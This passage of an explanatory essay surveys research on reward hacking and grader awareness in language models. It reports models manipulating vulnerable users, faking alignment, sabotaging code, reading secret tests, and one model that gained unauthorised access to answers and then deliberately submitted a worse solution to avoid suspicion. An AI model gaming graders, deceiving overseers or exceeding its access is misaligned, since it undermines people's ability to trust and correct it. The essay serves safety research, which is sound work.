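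The researchers next trained the model not to flatter or cheat on the early tasks. Tampering, the worst behaviour, became rarer but did not disappear. So the correction spread beyond the early tasks, which a pure change of belief about those tasks would not explain very well. But the rates of tampering are so low that it is hard to draw detailed conclusions from them.

Williams and colleagues studied a different limit in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler. The models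 behaved like the coding agent that takes shortcuts only where it expects no inspection. They could do this without understanding their own training, because they could identify vulnerable users from their messages.

Later work has found broader effects in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to hack and then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic had used. As expected, the model learned to hack. It also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage code, none of which the training had rewarded. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

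That last result suggests that training against known divergences in one setting may not carry over to another. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar result from a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, in which training against scheming carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the hacking also prevented the wider misconduct. More varied safety training helped too, as did inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. With this prompting, the model still learned to hack but not to deceive or sabotage. This fits the reasoning behind the method, since a model that hacks with permission is not defying its designers.

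In the Qwen benchmark, inoculation prompting did less well. The researchers trained the model with prompts that encouraged the hack, then removed the prompts and measured how much hacking remained. The prompts gave modest protection on average. In some runs the model had a low hacking rate, and in others it learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance most.

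The two studies are compatible because Anthropic's researchers measured whether hacking led to other kinds of misconduct, while the Qwen researchers measured hacking itself. A model could keep replacing tests without becoming generally untrustworthy. *Conditional Misalignment*, a 2026 paper, finds that common interventions can hide this wider misconduct until something in the context triggers it. An inoculated model that behaves well in ordinary evaluations may therefore still need testing in settings that resemble its training.

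In their first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues collected answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating and trained under an innocent one, which spread the cheating. Inoculation instead makes the training prompt the more permissive one, and then uses the model under an ordinary prompt. What a model learns from a reward seems to depend partly on how it interpreted its instructions, which a table of actions and rewards leaves out.

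### Signs of grader awareness in 2026

AI companies now look for thoughts about graders in the models they train, and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes a section on whether the model is aware of graders without saying so. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card also describes how the model once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

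Anthropic next found that, early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their work to suit. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness that the model never wrote down, so reading a model's reasoning can miss some of what designers want to know. The measurements are still hard to interpret. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, reports that two of Anthropic's measures of a related tendency, awareness of being tested, moved in opposite directions, and that Anthropic trusted the one that increased.

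In June, Anthropic (2026) described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single new model. Awareness of graders that the model did not write down was concentrated in coding environments where hacking was easiest. According to a summary of the system card by Digital Applied (2026), this awareness appeared in about 24% of training episodes in those environments, and about 6% showed signs that the model was trying to exploit its grader. In most of the episodes with this awareness, then, the model apparently only believed that something would score its work, which a model that seeks the intended outcome could also believe.

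Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affects what the model does. Its researchers used steering, which alters a model's internal activity, to suppress the representation of the grader. The model then earned less reward in training environments, so the representation had been affecting its behaviour. But the changes in behaviour were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. The researchers saw no large increase in misconduct.

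These findings agree with the o3 results in that attention to graders grew during training in both companies' models. Outside testing points to cheating as a practical consequence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. On METR's standard setup, the model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model.

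The findings seem to conflict on how much a model's attention to its grader matters. Suppressing that attention in Anthropic's model mainly changed the style of its work, while a new belief about the grader changed the late o3 checkpoint's rate of broken promises by 78 points. Safety training, which the o3 checkpoints lacked, may explain part of the difference. The interventions may explain some of it too. Steering makes a model think less about its grader, so it may fall back on habits that are already good. With the invented documents, the model can still think about its grader, but they change what it believes the grader rewards. A model could do well in the first experiment and badly in the second, and researchers would have to run both on the same model to find out.
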